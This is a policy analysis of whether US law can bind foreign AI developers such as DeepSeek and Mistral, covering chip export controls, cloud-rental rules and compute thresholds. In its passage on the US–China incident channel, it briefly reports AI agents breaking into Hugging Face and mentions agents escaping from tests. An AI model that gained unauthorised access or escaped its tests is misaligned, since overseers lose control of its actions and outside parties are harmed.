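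## Can a US statute bind a foreign developer?

California could subpoena and sue OpenAI in the company's home city. Doing the same to DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, China, would be much harder, and to Mistral, in Paris, somewhat harder. Both companies publish the weights of their largest models, and Americans use those models. Whether US law reaches either company depends on the size of its training runs, the wording of the law, the power of US courts over foreign companies, and what officials can block inside the United States.

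### How large the foreign runs are

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token, according to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a page of technical documentation. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* puts its pre-training data at more than 32 trillion tokens. The usual formula then gives:

6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (3.2 × 10^13) ≈ 9.4 × 10^24 operations

That figure is less than a tenth of the 10^26 threshold. It leaves out the later phases, in which DeepSeek trained separate specialist versions of the model and then trained a single model to reproduce their skills. Lawyers could argue over whether the specialists' training counts towards the final model. The answer hardly matters for the 10^26 threshold, because the later phases would need more than nine times as much computation as pre-training to reach it. But it could decide whether the model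 reaches the 10^25 threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, which would take only another 6 or 7 percent.

Mistral's training compute has to be estimated from its hardware. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company trained Mistral Large 4 over roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. If each chip delivered 10^15 useful operations per second, two and a half times what Meta got from its older chips, sixty days of training would come to about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the 10^26 threshold. This is probably too high, because for a model with 49 billion active parameters it implies about 70 trillion tokens of data, more than twice what DeepSeek used. To reach 10^26 in that time, each chip would have had to run at almost the maximum speed Nvidia quotes for 8-bit arithmetic,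 which training runs don't come near. Mistral later added three weeks of reinforcement learning, but at the same assumed speed that adds only about 0.7 × 10^25 operations.

On these figures, neither company is a frontier developer under the three state laws or the FRONTIER Act, though either could have a larger unreleased model that outsiders couldn't estimate. If each company's largest run grew fourfold a year, the rate Heim and Koessler give for the field, Mistral would cross 10^26 in a little over a year and DeepSeek in under two. The legal questions therefore concern the companies' next models.

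### Whether the definitions cover them

California's definition of a frontier developer covers anyone who trains a large enough model and doesn't specify where the training must take place. New York's registration rule applies to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, which would include a foreign company offering a chatbot to New Yorkers.

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act covers "an entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce". In US law, foreign commerce means trade between the United States and other countries, not all business done abroad. Both companies meet that test if they sell Americans access to their models. It would be less clear whether a developer that only posted free weights on a website met it, although American firms could build businesses on those weights.

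The same phrase also limits the bill's financial tests. To count as a large frontier developer, a company must have spent at least $1 billion on AI development, but the bill counts only amounts "paid or incurred in interstate or foreign commerce". Salaries in Hangzhou and electricity from a Chinese utility don't obviously qualify. DeepSeek could therefore spend several billion dollars and still fall in the lightest tier, which requires no safety framework, audit or registration, while an American rival with the same budget would have to meet all three requirements. The drafters probably didn't intend this, and Congress could fix it by deleting the phrase.

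A foreign company that fits a statute's definition may still not owe every duty in it. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a general reference to foreign commerce isn't clear enough. If a provision lacks a clear statement, courts ask what conduct it is aimed at and whether that conduct happened in the United States.

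Under that approach, the FRONTIER Act's transparency report requirement would probably apply to a foreign developer that offers its model to American users, wherever the training took place, because deploying a model triggers the duty. The ban on developing a model without registration probably wouldn't apply to a training run in Hangzhou or France, which happens entirely abroad. Similarly, the Commerce Secretary could use the Act's emergency power to suspend a model's release in the United States but probably couldn't stop a foreign training run. Congress could extend either provision abroad by plainly saying so, as it did for employment discrimination law in 1991 after the Supreme Court refused to apply that law to Americans working overseas.

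States face other limits because the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade with foreign nations and among the states, but they can still set conditions for selling to their residents. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms were in other states. By that logic, California can require a transparency report from a French company that offers its model there, but has little authority over a model that nobody in the state uses.

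A state law must also give way if it interferes with national foreign policy. In the closest precedent, the Supreme Court in 2003 struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe during the Nazi era, because the president had chosen to negotiate with European governments instead. DeepSeek could make a similar argument if California demanded its incident reports while the US government was negotiating with China on the same subject. Its argument would be weaker, though, because the president in the insurance case had already signed agreements.

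### Suing the company and collecting the money

A court also needs personal jurisdiction, which is authority over the defendant. A company's home courts can hear almost any claim against it, while courts elsewhere can hear only claims connected with what the company did there. Mistral has an office in California and sells to American customers, so a California court could probably hear a case about a model it offers in the state.

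California would have to base jurisdiction over DeepSeek on the company's app and its paid service for software developers. The federal appeals court that covers California made this easier in 2025, when it ruled in *Briskin v. Shopify* that an online business can fall within a state's jurisdiction without singling that state out. Jurisdiction would be doubtful if DeepSeek only uploaded weights to a public site and earned nothing from the Californians who downloaded them.

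Congress has more room than the states to bind foreign developers. In federal cases, a court deciding whether it has jurisdiction over a foreign company can sometimes count the company's dealings with the whole country, rather than with one state. In *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution restricts federal jurisdiction over foreign defendants less tightly than state jurisdiction.

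The government must then deliver the court papers, which it could probably do through Mistral's American operations. For DeepSeek, the normal route is an international treaty under which China's Ministry of Justice delivers the documents. That can take a year or more, and China may refuse a request it considers a threat to its sovereignty or security. Some American judges have allowed service on Chinese companies by email, but others think the treaty forbids it.

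If DeepSeek ignored the case, the court could rule against it by default, but collecting the money would be harder because courts in most countries, including the United States, won't collect another government's fines. A French court might enforce an American judgment in a private contract dispute, but it would probably refuse to collect a penalty owed to California, and a Chinese court would almost certainly refuse.

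The government would therefore depend on what the company has in the United States, such as bank balances and payments due from customers. Mistral also has a commercial reason to cooperate. Its release announcement quotes Booz Allen, a large contractor to the US government, on how well Large 4 found flaws in source code, and a company seeking customers like that can't easily ignore an American judgment. DeepSeek has far less visible business to lose, and a penalty of $1 million a day would have little effect on it if the government couldn't collect the money.

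### What officials could block

Where a court can't make a foreign developer pay, the government can still impose legal obligations on the American companies between the developer and its users. Congress did this with TikTok in 2024, when it passed a law to fine app stores and hosting companies for carrying the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. The US could enforce it without collecting anything in China, but enforcement depended on the president, who put it off for about a year.

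| | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted app or paid service | Congress could use the TikTok method; the Commerce Department can also ban some technology from "foreign adversaries", as it did with Russia's Kaspersky software in 2024 | A court could order Mistral to stop serving Americans after a violation; the foreign-adversary power doesn't cover France |
| Resale by US cloud firms | Congress could restrict it or attach conditions | Same |
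| Government use | Agencies can refuse it; Texas and New York barred DeepSeek from state devices in early 2025 | Agencies can require safety documents in contracts |
| Weights already downloaded | Nobody can recall them | Same |

Resale is the largest gap in the current proposals. DeepSeek put V4-Pro on Hugging Face, an American site, under the MIT licence, as The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports. That licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the model. NVIDIA includes V4-Pro in its developer documentation, with a notice that the company neither owns nor developed the model. The FRONTIER Act puts its duties on whoever trained a model, so a US cloud company could sell access to a foreign model above the threshold without having to publish a transparency report, even if the foreign developer had never published one.

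The bill could also put the more careful American company at a disadvantage. It counts fine-tuning together with the original training run towards the threshold, so a US firm that fine-tuned a very large foreign model to refuse dangerous requests could arguably become a frontier developer, even though it did a tiny share of the training. A competitor that hosted the unmodified model would have no obligations under the bill.

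US consumer product law treats the importer of a foreign-made toy or appliance as its manufacturer. Congress could likewise make the first US company to sell access to a large foreign model responsible for testing it and publishing the results. That company could report what the model is able to do, though not what happened during training.

None of this reaches private copies. At one byte per parameter, V4-Pro takes up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Running it requires a server with several expensive chips, so a law could deter large businesses from using it. A law could also keep later versions off American sites, but the same files would remain available from sites abroad.

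### The competition argument

The difficulty of reaching foreign developers supports the main political objection to all these laws, which is that customers and investment will move to foreign rivals if only American companies must disclose, undergo audits and wait for tests. On this view, the United States would then lose its lead and its influence over how safely others build the technology. President Trump reportedly withdrew a draft testing order in May 2026 out of a similar worry about China.

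The objection is stronger if the foreign models also have weaker safeguards. Mistral reports that in its cybersecurity tests, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused 51 percent of harmful requests and Large 4 refused 97 percent. Mistral was testing a competitor, so these numbers need independent confirmation, but a difference that large is hard to explain by the choice of questions alone.

A US statute could bind foreign developers by attaching a duty to selling a model in the United States, which would apply to everyone in the American market. US companies would still bear the cost of compliance when they competed abroad, but many already do similar compliance work there. The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models offered in Europe, wherever their developers are based.

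Reporting also costs little. The Commerce Department estimated 333 hours a year for its 2024 rule. Even ten times that, at an assumed $200 an hour, would cost less than 1 percent of a $100 million training run. There is no good evidence yet on the cost of audits, because Illinois's audit requirement doesn't start until 2028.

Delay probably matters more to developers than paperwork, and Mistral's release of Large 4 is a small example. The company showed the model to the public on October 6 and planned to hold back the weights for about three weeks while developers, security specialists and government authorities tested it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported the release on October 29. Mistral kept improving the model through further training in the meantime, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work,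 rose from 28 to 41 percent. A compulsory wait would hurt more, since Mistral chose this delay and could sell access throughout.

How long American developers can be delayed without losing their lead depends on how far ahead they are. In January 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. Both estimates predate the models of late 2026. In blind comparisons that Mistral published with the Large 4 weights, graders preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 on 78 percent of coding prompts, and preferred Large 4 to three leading Chinese open models. This suggests that the best open models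 still trailed in October, but a preference score for coding can't be converted into months.

The reporting laws take almost nothing from the US lead of about seven months, because a developer can publish a transparency report on the day it releases a model. A 30-day government test would use up about a seventh of the lead if it delayed every release by the full 30 days. The open-ended pause in the Sanders–Casar bill could use up all of it. Foreign developers might slow down too, since they learn from American research and sometimes train on the outputs of American models, but nobody has measured how much of their progress depends on this. Competition is therefore a weak objection to disclosure and audits, but a serious objection to a long pause that only the United States observes.

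The short lead also limits what domestic safety rules can achieve. If an American company keeps a dangerous ability behind safeguards, a foreign model with the same ability may be free to download within a year. US controls on chips and cloud services might lengthen that delay, but only other governments can impose duties directly on their own developers.

### Agreement between governments

An arrangement with the European Union would be fairly easy to design. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and requires its developer to assess risks and report serious incidents. Mistral Large 4 probably exceeds that threshold. Congress could let Mistral file its European documents in Washington, much as New York and Illinois are willing to accept equivalent federal reports.

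China is harder. After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced regular talks and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, relays the White House's statement that the group would meet by November. China's foreign ministry described the talks as covering both the risks and the benefits of AI, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

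In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

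Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it puts no duty on companies that train models. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports a broader agreement on safety. Binding rules still seem unlikely. Trump opposed any global regulation that might constrain AI at the same gathering, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). There is no clear public record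 that the new dialogue has held a formal session.

The warning channel is the most concrete result so far, but the US and China still have to decide which incidents would trigger it. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests a warning whenever an AI agent gets unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an agent broke into a Chinese company the way OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, it would trigger a warning under Triolo's suggestion but probably not under the narrower focus Chan expects. California's legislature faced the same choice when it defined incidents in SB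 53.

Triolo also points out that each government would first have to make its own developers report serious incidents. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report major cybersecurity incidents within hours, though that rule wasn't written for AI agents that escape from tests. US federal law imposes no general duty on frontier developers to report such escapes. Until Congress creates one, the US government could warn China only about incidents it learned of from a state agency, the company or the news.

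## Controlling foreign training through chips and cloud computing

The US government can't easily make DeepSeek report a training run, but it can forbid Nvidia from selling DeepSeek the chips for one. Nvidia and AMD, both in California, design most of the advanced AI chips sold outside China, and TSMC in Taiwan makes the vast majority of them. The US can enforce a rule on these companies without a Chinese court's help, because they have staff, customers and bank accounts within reach of American prosecutors.

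The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made in other countries with certain US technology. In October 2023 BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs these controls, applied the rule worldwide to sales to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. For shipments to China itself, BIS would refuse licences by default, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). A seller therefore needs US permission to ship a Taiwanese-made chip to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore.

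Export controls on AI chips are a form of licensing, which the US doesn't impose on its own AI developers, although officials judge the buyer and destination, not the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can act quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts it from the usual duty to take public comments first. It can issue an "interim final rule" that binds companies on the day of publication. The reporting rule that BIS proposed for American developers in 2024, under a different statute, never got past the comment stage.

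### Foreign customers of US cloud companies

A developer can also rent chips from a cloud company. On January 29, 2024, Commerce proposed a rule for US cloud companies. The rule carried out a clause in Biden's AI order and an order about foreign hackers that President Trump had signed in January 2021. Each company would have had to verify the identity of its foreign customers, make its foreign resellers do the same, and certify its procedures to Commerce every year. If a foreign customer was training a large model that could help with cyberattacks, the company would have had to report the run, normally within 15 days.

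The proposal would have given the US government information about foreign training without asking the foreign developer for anything. But the interim threshold in Biden's order, 10^26 operations, was high for that purpose. Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much later model, was trained with well under that number.

The comment period closed in April 2024, and Commerce appears not to have issued a final rule. Trump's 2021 order is still in effect, so Commerce could still finish the identity checks, but Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which contained the instruction to collect reports on training runs.

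### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before Biden left office, BIS issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended on the destination. The law firm Hughes Hubbard & Reed's guide *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the resulting system to the Allied rationing system of the First World War.

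- Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely.
- China, Russia, Iran and other countries under arms embargoes could buy none.
- Everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, got a national quota.

The quotas were set in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores 15,832. A buyer outside the embargoed countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. Larger projects needed an authorisation. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a company from the US or an allied country could get a single approval to build data centres around the world if it kept at least 75 percent of its controlled chips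 in the US and allied countries. A company from the middle group could apply for a national approval for more than six times its whole country's ordinary quota.

The rule would also have required developers to get a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Open weights were exempt, since US export law generally doesn't cover published information. The rule also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so better open models would have narrowed the control. A companion provision would have extended the control to some models trained abroad on US-controlled chips, which is probably the closest any US rule has come to governing the product of foreign training.

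Chip makers objected to the rule's breadth. In its comments, the Semiconductor Industry Association, or SIA (2025), disputed the government's claim that the rule addressed only the starkest risks and left most AI technology alone. It complained that the quotas covered mainstream products regardless of their intended use, even for small clusters. The exemption for small orders partly answers this complaint, but a worldwide licence requirement is a clumsy way to stop chips being diverted to one country.

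Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The formal repeal took another 18 months, and BIS issued no comparable replacement during that time.

The announcement also left some doubt about what remained in force. On May 31, 2026, BIS issued guidance confirming that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to Chinese-owned buyers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes the guidance as clarifying that the pause had never suspended the older rule. But the guidance let genuine data centre operators keep using chips they already had "until further notice" (BIS, 2026).

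### Selling the H200 to China

Meanwhile, the administration had loosened the restrictions on China itself. On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip one generation behind its Blackwell line, to approved Chinese customers, and that the government would take 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026, BIS replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026).

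BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) caps a seller's shipments of a product to China at half the volume it sells in the United States. The seller must also confirm that no banned user will get access to the chips, even remotely. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), the Chinese importer must screen its customers for names on US blacklists and ties to foreign militaries. It is hard to see how BIS could check this screening inside China.

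By May 11 Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. The licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe show 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, two firms that the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. Neither chipmaker had delivered any by that date, and Nvidia later stopped its H200 shipments to China. The policy was still in force at the start of December, but it seems to have put few if any of these chips into Chinese data centres.

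### Renting restricted chips abroad

Chinese developers had less need to import chips because they could use them in other countries. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after the US tightened its controls on China. On ChinaTalk's January 2025 podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of this growth to ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Renting computing capacity looked lawful because BIS had advised that a company selling it wasn't exporting anything to the user.

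BIS reversed that position in an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), released on November 16. The rule took effect on November 19, and the public can comment until January 19, 2027. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on closed weights.

Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP (equal to 758 H100s) to a company from China or another embargoed country. The count includes linked data centres that share work, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a cluster between two buildings. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers a data centre whose direct customer trains models on behalf of a Chinese company. The rule exempts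 computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those in online shops.

This threshold is far below any in the safety laws. At the speed Meta reported for Llama 3, 758 H100s would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, and about a year to repeat the pre-training of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Biden's order required reports only on clusters more than a hundred times as powerful. A low threshold makes sense because BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from assembling a large cluster out of smaller rentals.

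The rule requires a supplier to obtain the checks a data centre has run on its own customers, including checks for indirect Chinese ownership. If the data centre refuses to provide them, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the forbidden use unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before shipping. An operator that starts renting covered chips to a Chinese company above the threshold after delivery also needs authorisation, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that were already doing so have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that the rule doesn't make clear which existing contracts qualify for that period.

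A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the seller files monthly reports on the buyers, locations and quantities. A third part makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made at foreign factories. This was already a problem in 2024, when analysts found a TSMC-made component in a Huawei AI processor, even though US controls barred TSMC from supplying Huawei.

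The largest remaining gap is in the United States. The November rule doesn't cover chips that have never left the country, so a Chinese company can apparently still rent time on chips in a Virginia data centre. The abandoned 2024 cloud proposal would at least have required the cloud provider to identify such customers and report very large training runs.

BIS may also have exceeded its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority to regulate rented computing. The House has passed the bill, but it hasn't become law. BIS can reply that the rule covers exports and later transfers of physical chips, which it ordinarily regulates. That argument is strong for new shipments, weaker for chips that a foreign operator bought lawfully years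 ago and hasn't moved, and weakest for BIS's claim that some of these rentals had been illegal since 2023.

### The Megaspeed case

These controls can fail if nobody enforces them. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company and a major Nvidia customer, came under suspicion in 2024 of diverting restricted chips to China. Commerce opened an inquiry and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list the next month, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

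The inquiry then slowed. According to a New York Times report described by Lau and colleagues, Commerce agents had spent months on the case when Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the Justice Department took it over in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Commerce took no public action against Megaspeed for about another year, until a personal scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive put the company in the news.

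On November 23, 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed and six related firms in Southeast Asia to its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies that can't receive US-controlled goods without a licence. BIS will presume that it should refuse any application. Megaspeed says its business is lawful. It has hired lawyers for an internal investigation, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*. The criminal investigation continues.

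It is unclear how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, noted that Commerce had left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. He argued that the listing would therefore barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, however, a separate worldwide rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, so the omission matters mainly for weaker products. That seems right, since BIS kept the worldwide rule in November. But by the time of the listing, Nvidia had been refusing to sell to Megaspeed for 17 months, so any damage the listing could have prevented was probably done much earlier.

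The delay affected other companies too. The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026) notes that Commerce had not added anyone to the list since October 2025, and that Reuters had reported in June that the US was holding off on adding DeepSeek. Officials can impose export restrictions on companies overnight, but they can also quietly decline to do so while trade talks are under way or a large exporter objects.

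### The bills in the defence package

Congress is trying to take some of that discretion away. As originally written, the AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) would have given Congress 30 days to block certain chip exports to China by passing a joint resolution. A House committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Because the president can veto a joint resolution, this version would have let Congress object to exports but given it little power to stop them.

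The revised version is stricter. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that this version would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and would restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad. Lau and colleagues describe an updated draft with a permanent ban. The sales ban in the version Eastland describes would not cover the H200, so a president could keep licensing its sale. The remote access clause may be more important, because it could give the November rule the clear statutory basis it lacks.

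The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447) would have the Commerce Department require exported AI chips to carry a location tracker or another means of monitoring inventory. Nvidia and other companies had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on November 30, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud customers to use its chip-location software. A third measure, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China after a period of negotiation with allies.

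House and Senate leaders had approved adding all three measures to the yearly defence bill, and Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent they needed, agreed on December 3. As of December 4, the final text wasn't public and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades, so the three measures have a much better chance than any of the frontier safety bills. A similar attempt failed in late 2025, when Nvidia and the White House got Congress to drop a bill that would have given American buyers priority in buying chips.

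### Whether the controls slow foreign training

Nobody seems to have measured how much faster Chinese developers would have progressed with unlimited chips. The best evidence that the controls matter comes from the developers themselves. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese companies also wouldn't have rented so much capacity in Malaysia if they could have bought the same chips at home.

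The size of DeepSeek's training runs fits this account. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the usual formula. V4-Pro, released in 2026, took about 9.4 × 10^24, less than three times as many. At the field's normal growth rate, the number would have increased at least fourfold over that period of more than a year. But DeepSeek might have chosen a smaller run because its methods had improved, or used its extra computing power for later training that this estimate omits.

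Smuggling is the main evidence on the other side. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath on December 1 that some of its chips had reached China, but maintained that the company never sold to a customer it expected to divert them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The table converts this estimate and other quantities into training time, assuming every chip performs like the H100s Meta used and all of them work on one training run.

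| Batch of chips | Number | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Rental threshold in the November 2026 rule | 758 | 10 years |
| Yearly licence-free import under the AI Diffusion Rule | 1,700 | 4.7 years |
| H200-class chips approved for Alibaba | 75,000 | 39 days |
| Median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 | 21 days |
| H200-class chips approved for Tencent | 150,000 | 19 days |
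| All chips approved for China by May 2026 | 880,000 | 3.3 days |

If the median estimate is about right, the chips smuggled in a single year could have supported a training run above the US threshold. But smugglers sell in small lots to many buyers, and a developer can't easily link scattered chips into one cluster. Smuggling therefore helps Chinese companies serve their users and run experiments more than it helps them train the largest models. The approved sales would have been more useful for training, because they would have gone in bulk to companies with their own data centres. On these numbers, the government's licences could have weakened the controls more than smuggling did in 2024.

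China's domestic chips raise a longer-term problem. The Business Times says the strongest argument against the hawks is that shutting Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its products. This is plausible, but Beijing was subsidising its chip industry before the controls and would probably not have stopped if Nvidia had kept selling. How quickly Huawei can replace Nvidia depends largely on which chipmaking machines its manufacturers can get. ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines, still expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China, although it is not allowed to sell its best machines there. The MATCH Act could therefore be as important as the limits on chip sales.

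More efficient training methods may weaken the controls more than smuggling does. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, a reduced version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rules and that BIS banned in 2023. V3 matched Meta's largest Llama 3 model on many tests with less than a tenth of the computation. As methods like these improve and spread, a fixed number of chips will train a more capable model each year. American developers can use the same methods on far more chips, so the controls may preserve a US lead long after they stop preventing China from developing any particular AI capability.

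That would satisfy officials who want to stay ahead of China militarily. It does less for people worried about a model that can help build a biological weapon, because that danger depends on what the model can do, not on how it ranks against other models. The controls delay such abilities only in the embargoed countries, probably by months rather than many years for any given ability. They don't slow Mistral, and they don't require a developer anywhere to test a model or report an accident.

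## The 10^26 threshold and how it has aged

Efficient training methods weaken both chip controls and safety laws that cover models based on the size of their training runs. State and federal legislators have kept the 10^26 threshold from Biden's 2023 executive order, although developers have since changed how they make models more capable.

### Where the number came from

Biden's order gave no reason for choosing 10^26. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, complains that no government has justified either that figure or the European Union's 10^25.

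Officials most likely wanted a threshold just above the largest models of the time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train, about a fifth of the threshold. Heim and Koessler say a threshold above existing models focuses oversight on the models whose abilities are hardest to predict, but may miss smaller, dangerous ones. The EU's lower threshold covers models already in use, but also burdens the developers of some that turn out to be harmless. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported to exceed 10^26 operations.

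Epoch AI had forecast that the largest models would pass 10^26 in 2024 if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. This was nearly right, since the first model above the threshold in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. By the time Newsom signed SB 53 that September, at least one known model had exceeded the threshold.

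The order's separate threshold for biological models, 10^23, looked doubtful even sooner. Hooker notes that a protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeds it sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models. The biological threshold also applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a developer could keep such data below half of the total and face the general threshold instead.

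### Which models exceed it now

Epoch AI's estimates for some well-known American models show how few are clearly above the threshold.

| Model | Estimated training operations | Main basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | Chip-hours |
| Grok-3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | Hardware, training time and company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with other models |
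| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 6.4 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Hardware and training time |

Epoch thinks Anthropic probably used between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations to train Claude Opus 4, though this estimate is speculative. The range includes the threshold, so an outsider can't tell whether the model counts as a frontier model.

When a developer discloses too little to calculate training compute directly, Epoch estimates it from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating compute to score, using models whose training compute is known. It then finds the compute that matches the new model's score on each curve and takes the median. When Epoch tested the method on models with known totals, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. For DeepSeek-V2, the method gave 4.6 × 10^24 operations when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24. If the GPT-4.5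 estimate were too low by the average factor, training the model would have taken 1.4 × 10^26 operations, which is above the threshold.

Epoch doesn't use this method for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores also depend on how much computation they use while doing so. This excludes many of the most capable recent models.

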